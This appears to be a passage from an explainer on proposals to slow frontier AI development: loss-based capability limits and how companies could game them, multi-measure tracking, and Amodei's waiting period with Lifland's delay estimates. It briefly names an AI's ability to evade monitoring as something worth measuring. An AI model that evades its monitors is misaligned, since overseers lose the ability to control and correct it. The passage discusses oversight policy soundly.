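| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Companies could also manipulate the measure. According to oaoage, how a company trains a model or formats the test can affect the result. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but a limit would give them a reason to make a model look worse. For example, a company could leave out training data that resembled the test and still build a model just as capable at everything else.

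A common limit would also need a common test, because each company measures loss on its own private code. An outside organization could hold one secret test for all of them, but that would not fix the problem with reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing power. Several measures are harder to game than one, but companies would have to agree in advance on what to do when the results conflict.

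### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause in AI development but wants legislation to slow it. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help improve its successors. Regulators would have to recognize a large advance, but they would not need to know how close the model was to superintelligence.

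Researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait, so a 90-day period would cost less than 90 days of progress. If the new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $w$ days loses

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of work at the new pace. With a 90-day wait, the loss is 15 days if $s$ is 1.2 and 45 days if $s$ is 2. The rule therefore has little effect when AI contributes little to research, and more effect as the feedback loop gets stronger.

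In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the total delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Waiting period | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic has agreed to try | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

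The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. Amodei's wording covers only significantly better models, so a company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Someone would also have to check which models the company's researchers were using. Amodei separately proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the same access as employees.

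Anthropic recently delayed a pretraining run by six weeks without stopping its other research. Lifland's model suggests that this postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay was slightly longer.

A waiting period is useful only if people do something with the time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a similar study would fit into 90 days but not 60. Such a study could find a reason to keep restricting the model, but it would not show how to make a superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks that will take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, since the US lead is much shorter than that. Amodei believes people can build AI safely and thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. But his proposal would let an agency extend the waiting period substantially, which could matter a great deal if safety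 research takes longer than he expects.
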